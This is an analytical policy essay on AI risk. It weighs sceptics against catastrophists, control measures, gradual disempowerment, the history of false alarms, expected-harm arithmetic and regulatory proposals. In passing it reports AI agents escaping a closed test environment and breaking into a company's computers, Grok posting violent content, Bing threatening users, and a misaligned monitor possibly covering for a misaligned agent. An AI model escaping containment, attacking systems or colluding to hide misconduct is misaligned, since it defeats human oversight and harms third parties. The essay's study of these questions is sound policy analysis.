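Whether competition makes companies careless depends on how much carelessness hurts their business. Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars as an example. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo, lost its licence and closed. Waymo, the most cautious of the three, succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that companies in many industries have long raced to cut corners, and that regulators have often solved the problem by making companies pay for the harm they cause.

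They admit that social media turned out differently because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Dangerous AI could resemble either case. A car crash is immediate evidence of a company's carelessness, but a model with the wrong aims may behave well and make a profit for years.

Some companies also release AI before testing it properly. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent sexual fantasies about X's chief executive. X briefly took Grok down, and the AI Futures Project notes that people went back to asking it factual questions as soon as it was restored. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail earlier, less important tests.

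A company can also show restraint in a race. Singal reports that in 2026, after the July incidents, OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. But OpenAI had already built the model, and Coxon's complaint was about the race to build such systems. Holding back a release is easier than holding back the research.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret. The AI Futures Project thinks this omits the most important part of the subject. Armed forces depend on the same companies as everybody else, so a government that fears falling behind a rival may avoid restricting those companies. Armed forces also have less reason than car manufacturers to worry about lawsuits. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, thinks that China has to become properly frightened of AI too, presumably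 because a race between two countries won't end if only one of them is frightened.

### Control without alignment

Even if an AI system's aims might be wrong, people could still limit what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on this approach. They recommend giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it while it works, and building in circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Simpler, more reliable AI systems could monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would also strengthen the systems that an AI might attack, which would help against human criminals too.

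The AI Futures Project considers such measures valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts they would work against far more capable AI. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will probably protect you from an ordinary criminal, but nothing will protect you from Israel's intelligence service. Besides using passwords, spy agencies work hard to check that their own staff are loyal, which is roughly what alignment means for AI.

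The July incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because better isolation would probably have prevented the Anthropic incident. But OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment, and OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. The controls that failed were ordinary ones, which better engineering can improve, and the agents were much less capable than the systems this argument is about. Defenders will also have better AI, but it will help only if they can trust it, because a misaligned monitor might not report a misaligned agent.

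### Which predictions have failed

Pinker's record on the first premise is poor. By Alexander's account, Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would get past simple errors like GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he pointed to the mistakes models were then making and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". He now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to a report on his letter by the Chinese technology site IT Home. He also said he had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, which bears on the fourth premise and counts against his earlier optimism.

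Pinker (2026) returned to the argument on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander and his co-writers had called 2027 the most likely year, then about six weeks away, but acknowledges that their median estimates were later. In the passage he quotes, the killing also takes place in mid-2030, so the start of 2027 won't refute it.

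| Prediction | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pinker: language models will not keep improving rapidly | Wrong |
| Alexander: larger models will overcome the simple errors of GPT-3 | Right |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will spread slowly in high-stakes work | Largely right about institutions handing over decisions, less so about professionals consulting AI |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting or at persuading them against their own interests | Not settled |
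| AI Futures Project: the American military will sign large contracts with AI companies in late 2026 | Too slow; it signed contracts worth $800 million in mid-2025 |
| The paperclip story, if taken as a forecast: capable AI will follow commands literally in pursuit of one goal | Mostly wrong so far |

Most experiments don't test AI persuasion strictly enough, because participants have little at stake. Chatbots have shifted people's political opinions, but people lose nothing by changing an opinion. In another study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the most a persuaded participant could lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

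Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared to be modest. That is out of date, since a large and growing share of programmers now supervise agents that write the code. But computers can check much of the work in programming, and employment across the economy has not collapsed. The sceptics have been least accurate about what AI can do and considerably more accurate about how fast the rest of the world changes. The people who expect disaster have been right to expect rapid progress, but that is limited evidence about whether the systems will seek power, since no AI has yet pursued a long-term plan of its own.

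### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could also lose control of their future without any machine seeking power. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do almost all of that work, people would lose much of their bargaining power, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

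People could lose control of important institutions to AI without anyone planning it. Suppose a company's AI makes better decisions than its directors. A director who overrules it costs the company money, and a rival whose directors always defer will grow faster. After some years the directors still approve the decisions, but they no longer understand the business well enough to disagree. Something similar could happen in a ministry or an army. Each step would look sensible at the time, and each would make it harder to go back.

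This route still requires very capable AI and competition that pushes people to use it. It doesn't require the premise about power-seeking, so Pinker's and Arepo's objections don't apply to it, and it could happen even if AI perfectly obeyed its owners.

The view that AI is a normal technology also allows for serious harm. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives deferring to AI on most or all big company decisions, and questions whether the word "normal" fits such a future. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their concerns with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" catastrophes, such as an AI takeover, and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society. They expect people using AI for their own ends to cause serious problems, including inequality, concentrated power and the decline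 of democracy, but think these are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

They may be right, because a slow loss of influence gives people time to notice and respond. Workers without bargaining power would still have votes, and a legislature could require human decisions in courts or tax the profits of automated firms. Machines have also taken over most of people's old jobs before, and people found new ones. But earlier machines created work only humans could do, and AI that exceeded people at nearly everything might not. Votes are more durable than jobs, but governments that get most of their revenue from oil have often found it easier to ignore their citizens than governments that depend on taxing them. Revenue from AI could have the same effect.

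There is very little direct evidence for any of this yet. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used a chatbot to work out its tariffs, because popular chatbots gave much the same odd formula when asked. The government denied this but, according to the AI Futures Project, refused to explain who had done the calculation. Even if the story was true, officials chose to ask a chatbot and could have ignored its answer. Stronger evidence would be a lasting fall in workers' share of national income, or organisations that could no longer function for a week without AI.

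## How much evidence should be needed before acting

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about advanced AI before anyone knows whether it will be catastrophic. People who favor waiting point to past false alarms, and people who favor acting point to warnings that society ignored. Each side can find plenty of examples, so it would be more useful to count both kinds of case.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

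Hansen and Tickner tried to count unnecessary precautions in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*. For an earlier volume, the editors had asked industry representatives for examples and received no suitable ones, so Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms, and concluded that only four really were.

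| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

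All four false alarms were American. The government vaccinated 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 it prepared for a maize disease that did far less damage than officials had feared. Regulators required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people, and were slow to approve irradiated food.

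Hansen and Tickner confirmed only 28 of the other 84 warnings, so the rest weren't necessarily right. They also counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the danger didn't exist. That excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government had restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no link, but the claim still led some British parents to stop vaccinating their children, so a false alarm can do harm without any regulation.

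The list of cases is itself biased, because most of the 88 came from a few writers who think society overreacts to risk and who presumably chose the examples that looked most foolish to them. Nobody has a list of every serious warning, including the forgotten ones, so four in 88 is not the share of all warnings that prove false. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also criticised an earlier version of the review for calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Counting such risks as real would make false alarms look rarer than they are. The review is a good answer to the claim that precaution is usually a mistake, but it is little help in judging the next warning.

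### Asbestos, the ozone layer and the year 2000

A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The diseases take decades to develop, so by the time the deaths had convinced everybody, many more people had already breathed in the dust that would kill them.

Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, before anyone had seen it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the layer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the historians of science Oreskes and Conway, who note that this prediction led people to look for damage. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments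 agreed to cut production of the gases, and they tightened the limits as the evidence grew. The layer is now slowly recovering. Hansen and Tickner still included it among the 88 cases they collected, because a 1994 book had dismissed it as a false alarm.

People still disagree about the response to the "millennium bug", or Y2K. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent as much as $500 billion on checking and replacing their systems, and on 1 January 2000 almost nothing went wrong. Quiggin (2004) argues in *The Y2K scare* that they wasted most of the money. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe did little or nothing, yet neither had serious trouble. One leading consultancy had expected about a third of the failures to come during 1999, but Quiggin notes that nobody reported a critical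 system failing that year. He thinks this was reason enough for most organisations to wait and repair whatever broke.

Peter de Jager, who had helped to publicise the Y2K problem, said that organisations paid because their systems had stopped working when tested with the new date (The Irish Times' *Y2K*). According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, software repairs went out worldwide and protected countries that had not prepared. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), is subtitled "Crisis Averted". The committee's chairman said that many organisations abroad had been too embarrassed to report their failures (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

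Neither side is neutral, since Quiggin had been a public sceptic before 2000 and the committee existed to deal with the problem. But Quiggin quotes an official finding that helps to reconcile them. In surveys before the end of 1999, more than 70% of companies said they had already had failures from the bug, yet the public had noticed almost none. So the fault was real and widespread, but most failures were easy to repair. Checking critical systems was probably worth the money, but much of the other work probably wasn't. No government seriously evaluated the effort afterwards, and the uneventful New Year couldn't settle the argument, because little would have gone wrong whether the precautions had worked or had been unnecessary.

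### Novels, radio and chatbots

Fears about new media return with each invention. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Critics had similar worries about novels in the 18th century, and later about television and social media.

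Orben finds that the same four stages recur. People become alarmed about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they treat each technology as unlike any before it. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the alarm shifts to it. Orben criticizes the research for coming too slowly to guide useful policy, but she doesn't conclude that the fears are always baseless.

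The worry about AI companions fits this pattern well, including the studies that can't establish whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some other ethical concerns about AI may also fade as people get used to it. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a new technology are less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young. But familiarity hasn't calmed people about AI so far. American adults under 30 have become both more familiar with it and more worried in recent years.

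### Why AI fits none of these cases neatly

AI-assisted fraud most resembles asbestos, because it already has victims investigators could count. Loss of control is more like ozone depletion before 1985, when people had only a prediction. But other scientists could check the chemistry behind Molina and Rowland's prediction in a laboratory, and satellites and ground stations could measure the ozone. No instrument measures how close an AI system is to escaping control, and researchers disagree far more about the theory. Manufacturers could also replace CFCs with other gases, whereas a company that gives up building more capable AI has no obvious substitute to sell.

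The millennium bug had a known cause and a fixed date, after which everyone could see the result. Loss of control over AI has no such date, so getting through 2027 without it wouldn't prove the sceptics right. The media scares, such as the one over a radio drama, were about what a technology might do to its audience. AI agents can also cause harm by acting directly, as OpenAI's did in July when they broke into a company's computers.

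The AI industry also behaves differently. Tobacco and oil companies played down dangers that their own researchers knew about, whereas the leaders of several AI companies publicise the danger and others in the industry deny it. That makes it harder to guess the truth from who is speaking. These cases show how people have gone wrong in both directions, but they can't be used to work out the odds for AI.

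### Waiting for proof

Waiting for proof avoids spending money on dangers that don't exist. It works well when a harm appears early, grows slowly and can be repaired. If AI seems to be reducing hiring in some occupation, a government can watch the payroll figures for another year before it pays for retraining. The delay will hurt some people, but retraining will still be possible afterward.

Requiring proof of harm before acting works badly when the proof comes only with the disaster. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after nine successful flights. Those successes were one reason people neglected warnings about its safety. Hansen and Tickner found a similar mistake in their 32 unsettled cases, where critics had treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

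Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have exploited the demand for proof. In disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate, companies paid for research that cast doubt on the danger and then said it was too early to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped with such a campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". He thought governments should do what was reasonable in the circumstances.

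Green's "always" is too strong, because people also ask for more evidence when they are right. Quiggin did so before 2000. In 1976, a British study found that swine flu gave volunteers only minor symptoms and concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary.

### Weighing expected harm

Another rule is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability, which gives the expected harm. A measure is then worthwhile if

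p × r × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm if nobody acts, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the measure.

For example, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million for swine flu vaccine. A flu pandemic in 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion. If vaccination would have prevented all of a similar loss, it was worth the price as long as the probability of an epidemic was above about 2%. Several theories at the time suggested that an epidemic was much more likely than that. The vaccine did more harm than the flu. Between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disease, several times the usual rate, and some died. Hansen and Tickner still don't think it's obvious that Ford was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

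The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel provides numbers for a similar calculation about AI. The panel considered a catastrophe in which AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That would be more than 830 million deaths in a world population of 8.3 billion.

| | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert's chance of the catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
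| Deaths if it happens | At least 830 million | At least 830 million |
| Expected deaths | About 8 million | About 41 million |

The figure of 41 million deaths is an average, not a forecast. It combines a 5% chance that at least 830 million people die with a 95% chance that no such catastrophe happens, which allows a comparison with other dangers and with the cost of preventing this one. The figure is too low in one respect, because it assumes the smallest death toll that counts, 10% of the population, while the worst outcomes would kill everyone. It also uses the median expert's estimate. The mean would probably be higher, because a few very worried experts would pull it up.

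### Why slowing down would not save 33 million lives

The two totals differ by about 33 million. The experts were comparing a world where AI advances slowly with one where it advances rapidly, whatever the reason, so the difference isn't an estimate of how many lives a policy of slowing AI down would save. Progress might be slow because the technology is harder to build than people expect. If governments instead held back AI that companies already knew how to build, some developers might continue in secret or move abroad.

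A slowdown would probably also be partial and temporary. Some of the deaths it prevented before 2050 would happen in later decades instead, unless researchers used the extra time to make AI safer. A policy that permanently closed a tenth of the gap between the two scenarios would save about 3 million expected lives, but one that let a more careless developer take the lead could cause more deaths.

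The benefits that a slowdown would delay count against it. On the same panel's median forecasts, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 1.15 million fewer people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. If that gap grew steadily from zero in 2030, rapid progress would prevent about 11.5 million deaths by 2050. That is about a third of the 33 million, from only three diseases, and better treatments for cancer and heart disease could prevent many more.

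So even on the worried experts' own numbers, it isn't obvious that slower AI development is better. But the forecasts about disease also compare two worlds, so they don't show how much would be lost in a slowdown, just as the other forecasts don't show how much it would save. The loss would depend on what slowed down. For example, a limit on frontier models wouldn't have to affect the specialised AI that reads mammograms.

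Other harms besides deaths matter too. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2031, compared with $46 billion if it is slow. The panel also saw roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Some precautions may also bring the benefits of AI sooner, because failures and misuse can make people distrust AI and put off using it, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

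### When tiny probabilities would justify anything

Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. You might think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth. But a billionth of a trillion is a thousand, and a thousand lives are worth more than a wallet, so under the expected-harm rule you should hand it over. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. A rule is flawed if anyone can use it to take your money by inventing a large enough threat, and critics suspect that arguments about extinction from AI work the same way. Their suspicion is most reasonable when those arguments also count the trillions of people who might live in the distant future.

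The worked example counts only people alive today, and 1% and 5% are not tiny probabilities. People insure their houses against less likely fires, and regulators take much smaller risks seriously. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1975 estimate that an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would happen once in every 250 to 25,000 years of running a reactor.

The objection does apply to some claims about AI. A fundraiser might say that your donation will reduce the chance of this catastrophe by one in a billion. Multiplied by 830 million deaths, that comes to almost one life saved, which makes the donation seem worthwhile. But nobody could ever check whether the reduction was one in a billion, one in a trillion or zero.

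A more serious weakness is that the 5% may not mean much. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, call estimating such a probability "not meaningful". Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which examples of rare events changed estimates by a factor of roughly a million. If the panel's 5% were too high by a factor of a million, the expected deaths would number about 41, not 41 million.

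When people disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, one approach is to work out how high it must be for a given measure to be worthwhile. Suppose a measure removes 1% of the risk but uses money that could otherwise save 1,000 lives. It is worth doing if the probability of the catastrophe is above about 0.012%. A more drastic measure that removes half the risk but delays cures that would have saved 11.5 million people is worth doing only if the probability is above about 2.8%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 10% should both accept the first measure, but they will disagree about the second. People can therefore agree on some measures without agreeing on the probability, though they do need to agree on it before taking the most drastic steps.

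### Taking precautions

Under the precautionary principle, a possible harm can be serious enough to justify action even if no one has calculated its probability. In the version governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The European Union has since written the principle into its law. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames resistance to it on industries that fear short-term costs and on scientists who insist on very strong evidence. A stricter version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce something new, as the law already does with medicines. The 2025 statement on superintelligence would apply this stricter version to AI.

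The Rio version is hard to object to, but it leaves open which measures are worth their cost. The stricter version can forbid too much, because doing without a technology may also be dangerous. In the late 1970s, American regulators considered banning nitrites, which preserve bacon but can turn into substances that cause cancer. Nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so a ban could also have killed people. Regulators instead made producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the first inspections, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing substances. This worked because chemists understood the reaction, and nobody yet understands misalignment that well.

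Critics of precaution often argue that the United States stopped ordering nuclear reactors out of fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and burned more coal, oil and gas as a result. Hansen and Tickner answer that the main reason was money. By September 1974, electricity companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned reactors by a year or more. Hansen and Tickner have a good case about the timing, but public opposition and safety rules can themselves make reactors more expensive.

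Hansen and Tickner also think people notice over-regulation quickly, which seems too optimistic. Nobody can name the patients who died because a drug arrived five years late, so excessive caution can last a long time before anyone complains.

### Keeping options open

When people expect to know more later, they can prefer measures they can reverse. In 1976, a member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine but storing it until an epidemic began. That would have spared everyone the vaccine harmed. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought waiting was too risky, because people would die before the doses reached clinics.

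A company that delays an AI model can still release it next year, but it can't take back weights it has published. That is a strong reason to wait when there is serious doubt about a model's safety. But delay can also have permanent effects, since a country that stops first may lose its lead for good, and people may die while a cure is delayed.

Storing the vaccine would also have worked only if the warning had come early enough. A plan to keep building AI and stop when something looks wrong depends on early warning too. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of the incidents in its own tests.

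### The evidence dilemma

AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. If governments act too early, they may get stuck with rules that don't work or that do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they act. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma".

Their own assessment shows how fast evidence can go out of date. It covers research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By the following summer, a new model could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. The assessment also came out five months before the July incidents.

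Waiting won't necessarily produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do afterwards, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. Outsiders who wait for proof may therefore need evidence that only the companies could provide.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors called for AI policy to be based on scientific understanding. They wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. They also wanted more research into marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Without that comparison, a government might restrict a chatbot for giving out information that anyone could find in a library. California's governor,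 Gavin Newsom, took a similar position that year when he vetoed an AI safety bill and said that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence.

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will overlook some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also easier to study than others. Stopping a model from insulting an ethnic group is fairly simple, but finding the subtler prejudices in how it describes people is much harder.

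Companies even have a reason not to look for evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against putting a product's dangers in writing. An opposing lawyer could, for example, use an engineer's email to a manager about a flaw as evidence in court.

They also accused five of Bommasani's co-authors of not disclosing their ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. Readers should know about such ties, and a later version of the argument lists them. But the ties don't show that the argument is wrong, any more than Coxon's wish for a slowdown shows that he is right.

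In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning the release of a certain kind of model. "Process" rules govern how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to register their largest models, report serious incidents, let outsiders assess the risks and protect employees who speak up. Food law has both, since it bans some ingredients and requires labels listing the others. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence.

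They propose 15 such measures and answer two objections. The first is that the measures would burden companies. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to take many of them. The second is that reporting will lead to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded a government that stricter rules were necessary.

The second reply is convincing. The first is weaker, because paperwork that is trivial for Google may not be for a small company. However, a rule that applied only to the most expensive models would exempt most small companies. A government could also collect reports for years to avoid a decision. Hansen and Tickner recommend doing research alongside measures that reduce a risk, not instead of them.

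The two sides are closer than they may appear. By July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group were also recommending tests before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms, and legal protection for independent researchers. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before restricting what companies may build.

A high standard of evidence is sensible for restrictions that are expensive and aimed at repairable harms. It makes much less sense for irreversible harms, because the evidence that met it might be the catastrophe itself. Governments could settle part of this disagreement in advance by deciding which test results or incidents would trigger which restrictions. Sceptics who expect the evidence never to appear would lose little by agreeing, but people who expect it soon would have to make sure they could detect the triggers in time.

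## Which policies answer which concern

Most AI regulations address only one or two of the public's concerns, though people often argue about regulation as if it were a single thing. For example, a law that makes banks refund victims of voice-cloning fraud does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control, and a limit on training new models doesn't help a graduate who can't find a first job.

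| Concern | Main responses | Who would act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Wage insurance, income support, help with first jobs | Governments | Most schemes help people who already had a job |
| Harm to consumers, especially children | Liability, age protections | Courts and legislatures | Courts act after the harm, and age checks cost privacy |
| Misuse | Better security, limits on access to dangerous abilities | Developers, banks, software companies | Nobody can limit access to a model once its weights are public |
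| Concentrated power | Competition law, disclosure rules | Competition authorities and legislatures | Disclosure doesn't stop a company from doing anything |
| Loss of control | Outside testing, limits on training | Governments and developers | Tests can miss dangers, and rivals may not comply |
| Higher electricity bills | Charging data centers for the grid capacity they need | Utility regulators | It affects only the bills |

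### Support for workers

In June 2026 Amodei proposed better tracking of job losses, wage insurance, tax credits for employers who keep their staff and, if necessary, long-term income support, according to ypyl's *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). When people lose a job and their next one pays less, wage insurance pays them part of the difference. If a scheme covered half the difference, someone whose salary fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year.

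Wage insurance and retention credits help people who already have jobs. But the American payroll study found that the gap for young workers arose mostly because employers hired fewer of them, and someone who was never hired has no previous wage to insure. A retention credit could even hurt young people slightly, because a firm that keeps its experienced staff has fewer vacancies. A subsidy for first jobs or apprenticeships would fit the evidence better. Governments could introduce one before economists agree on how much of the decline AI caused, because young people without work need the same help whatever the cause.

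Long-term income support for everybody is much more expensive, and payroll records don't yet show the mass unemployment that would justify it. A legislature could still pass it now and have it start automatically if employment fell below a set level.

### Liability and age protections

Liability makes companies pay for harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. The European Union's strict product-liability rules start on 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Amodei favors a more lenient standard, under which AI companies pay only if they failed to take reasonable care.

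Either standard could work in a case like Adam Raine's, where the family knows which chatbot he used and a court can read the conversations. Liability works much less well against fraud, because victims can seldom tell which program cloned a voice and the criminal most at fault is hard to find. Banks are easier to find, and they can delay suspicious payments. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, which gives the banks a reason to stop such payments.

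Age protections usually concern how chatbots treat children. A California law of 2025 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The evidence that chatbots make young people lonely is too weak to support banning chatbots for everyone under 18. But the case for a suicide procedure holds even if chatbots don't harm the average user, because the procedure costs companies little and might prevent a death. Stricter rules that exclude children would also burden adults, because a company can reliably exclude children only by making everyone prove their age.

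### Misuse and the dispute over open models

Developers can reduce misuse by restricting access to their models' most dangerous abilities. The US government has already made them do so. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. With tiers, a security firm might get a model that finds flaws in software, while the public gets one that refuses to look for them.

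Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to refuse harmful requests will never be a dependable defence, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, and people keep finding ways around refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters and software updates. The White House took a step in this direction in July by announcing "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for security problems that AI discovers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

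Restricting access conflicts with the aim of preventing a few companies from controlling the technology. When a developer publishes a model's weights, universities, small firms and poorer countries can use it without anyone's permission, but so can criminals, who can also remove its safeguards. Companies are wary of appearing to oppose open models. Anthropic warned in July that models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, but also said it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison.

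A developer could reduce this conflict by giving defenders access to the model a few months before publishing the weights. Power would still spread, just slightly later. This would work best for hacking, because companies can often fix a software flaw within weeks. It would work badly for biological weapons, because a country can't develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly.

Competition law creates a different conflict. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to develop AI more slowly, two dominant companies would be limiting what they produce by agreement, which American antitrust law generally forbids. Amodei has said it would help if the government mediated such talks or at least made them possible. Sacks replied that companies should stop pretending antitrust law must be suspended so they can "form a cartel", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces.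 A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to make a deal.

### Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

Incident reporting is one of a few measures that help with almost every concern. If AI companies had to report serious incidents, banks would learn about new kinds of fraud, regulators would learn which chatbots had harmed children, and other developers would learn how agents had escaped from a test. Anthropic has proposed that the largest developers report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires such reports from developers.

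Reporting rules can only reveal what a company has noticed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice their incidents. Whistleblower protection helps when an employee has seen the problem, because if the company doesn't act on their warning, they can take it to a regulator without losing their job. It could also help someone who knows that a company's product is harming children, or that the company is hiding plans to replace its workers.

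Such measures attract unusually wide support. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan draft from June, combined whistleblower protections with provisions on fraud, cybersecurity, jobs and frontier models (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

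Written disclosures are easier to manipulate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another that it actually follows. An outsider who reads only the first will learn little about how the company makes decisions.

### Proposals to slow or stop frontier AI

None of this would stop a company from training a model that it couldn't control. Several proposals would, at least in principle.

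| Proposal | Who would act | What would trigger it | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | The US government, with other countries | No set trigger, but the main worry is AI that automates AI research | With tools that still have to be developed |
| Amodei's November plan | Congress, then a regulator | A much more capable model, or abilities that outrun safety | Outside tests, audits and evaluators inside companies |
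| FRONTIER Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | A model that the government considers dangerous | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The same | Any release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | The same | Release or internal use of a model, or abilities growing faster than a set limit | Government evaluators inside companies |
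| Pause if the others do | The companies | Agreement from rivals or, in one version, a failed test | A shared auditor, in some versions |
| Ban on superintelligence | Congress, or many governments together | An attempt to build it | Probably by monitoring chips and data centers |

### The employees' letter

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from employees of the leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number later passed 1,300, and the signatories included Amodei and Pachocki. The letter, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary, but it doesn't call for a slowdown now.

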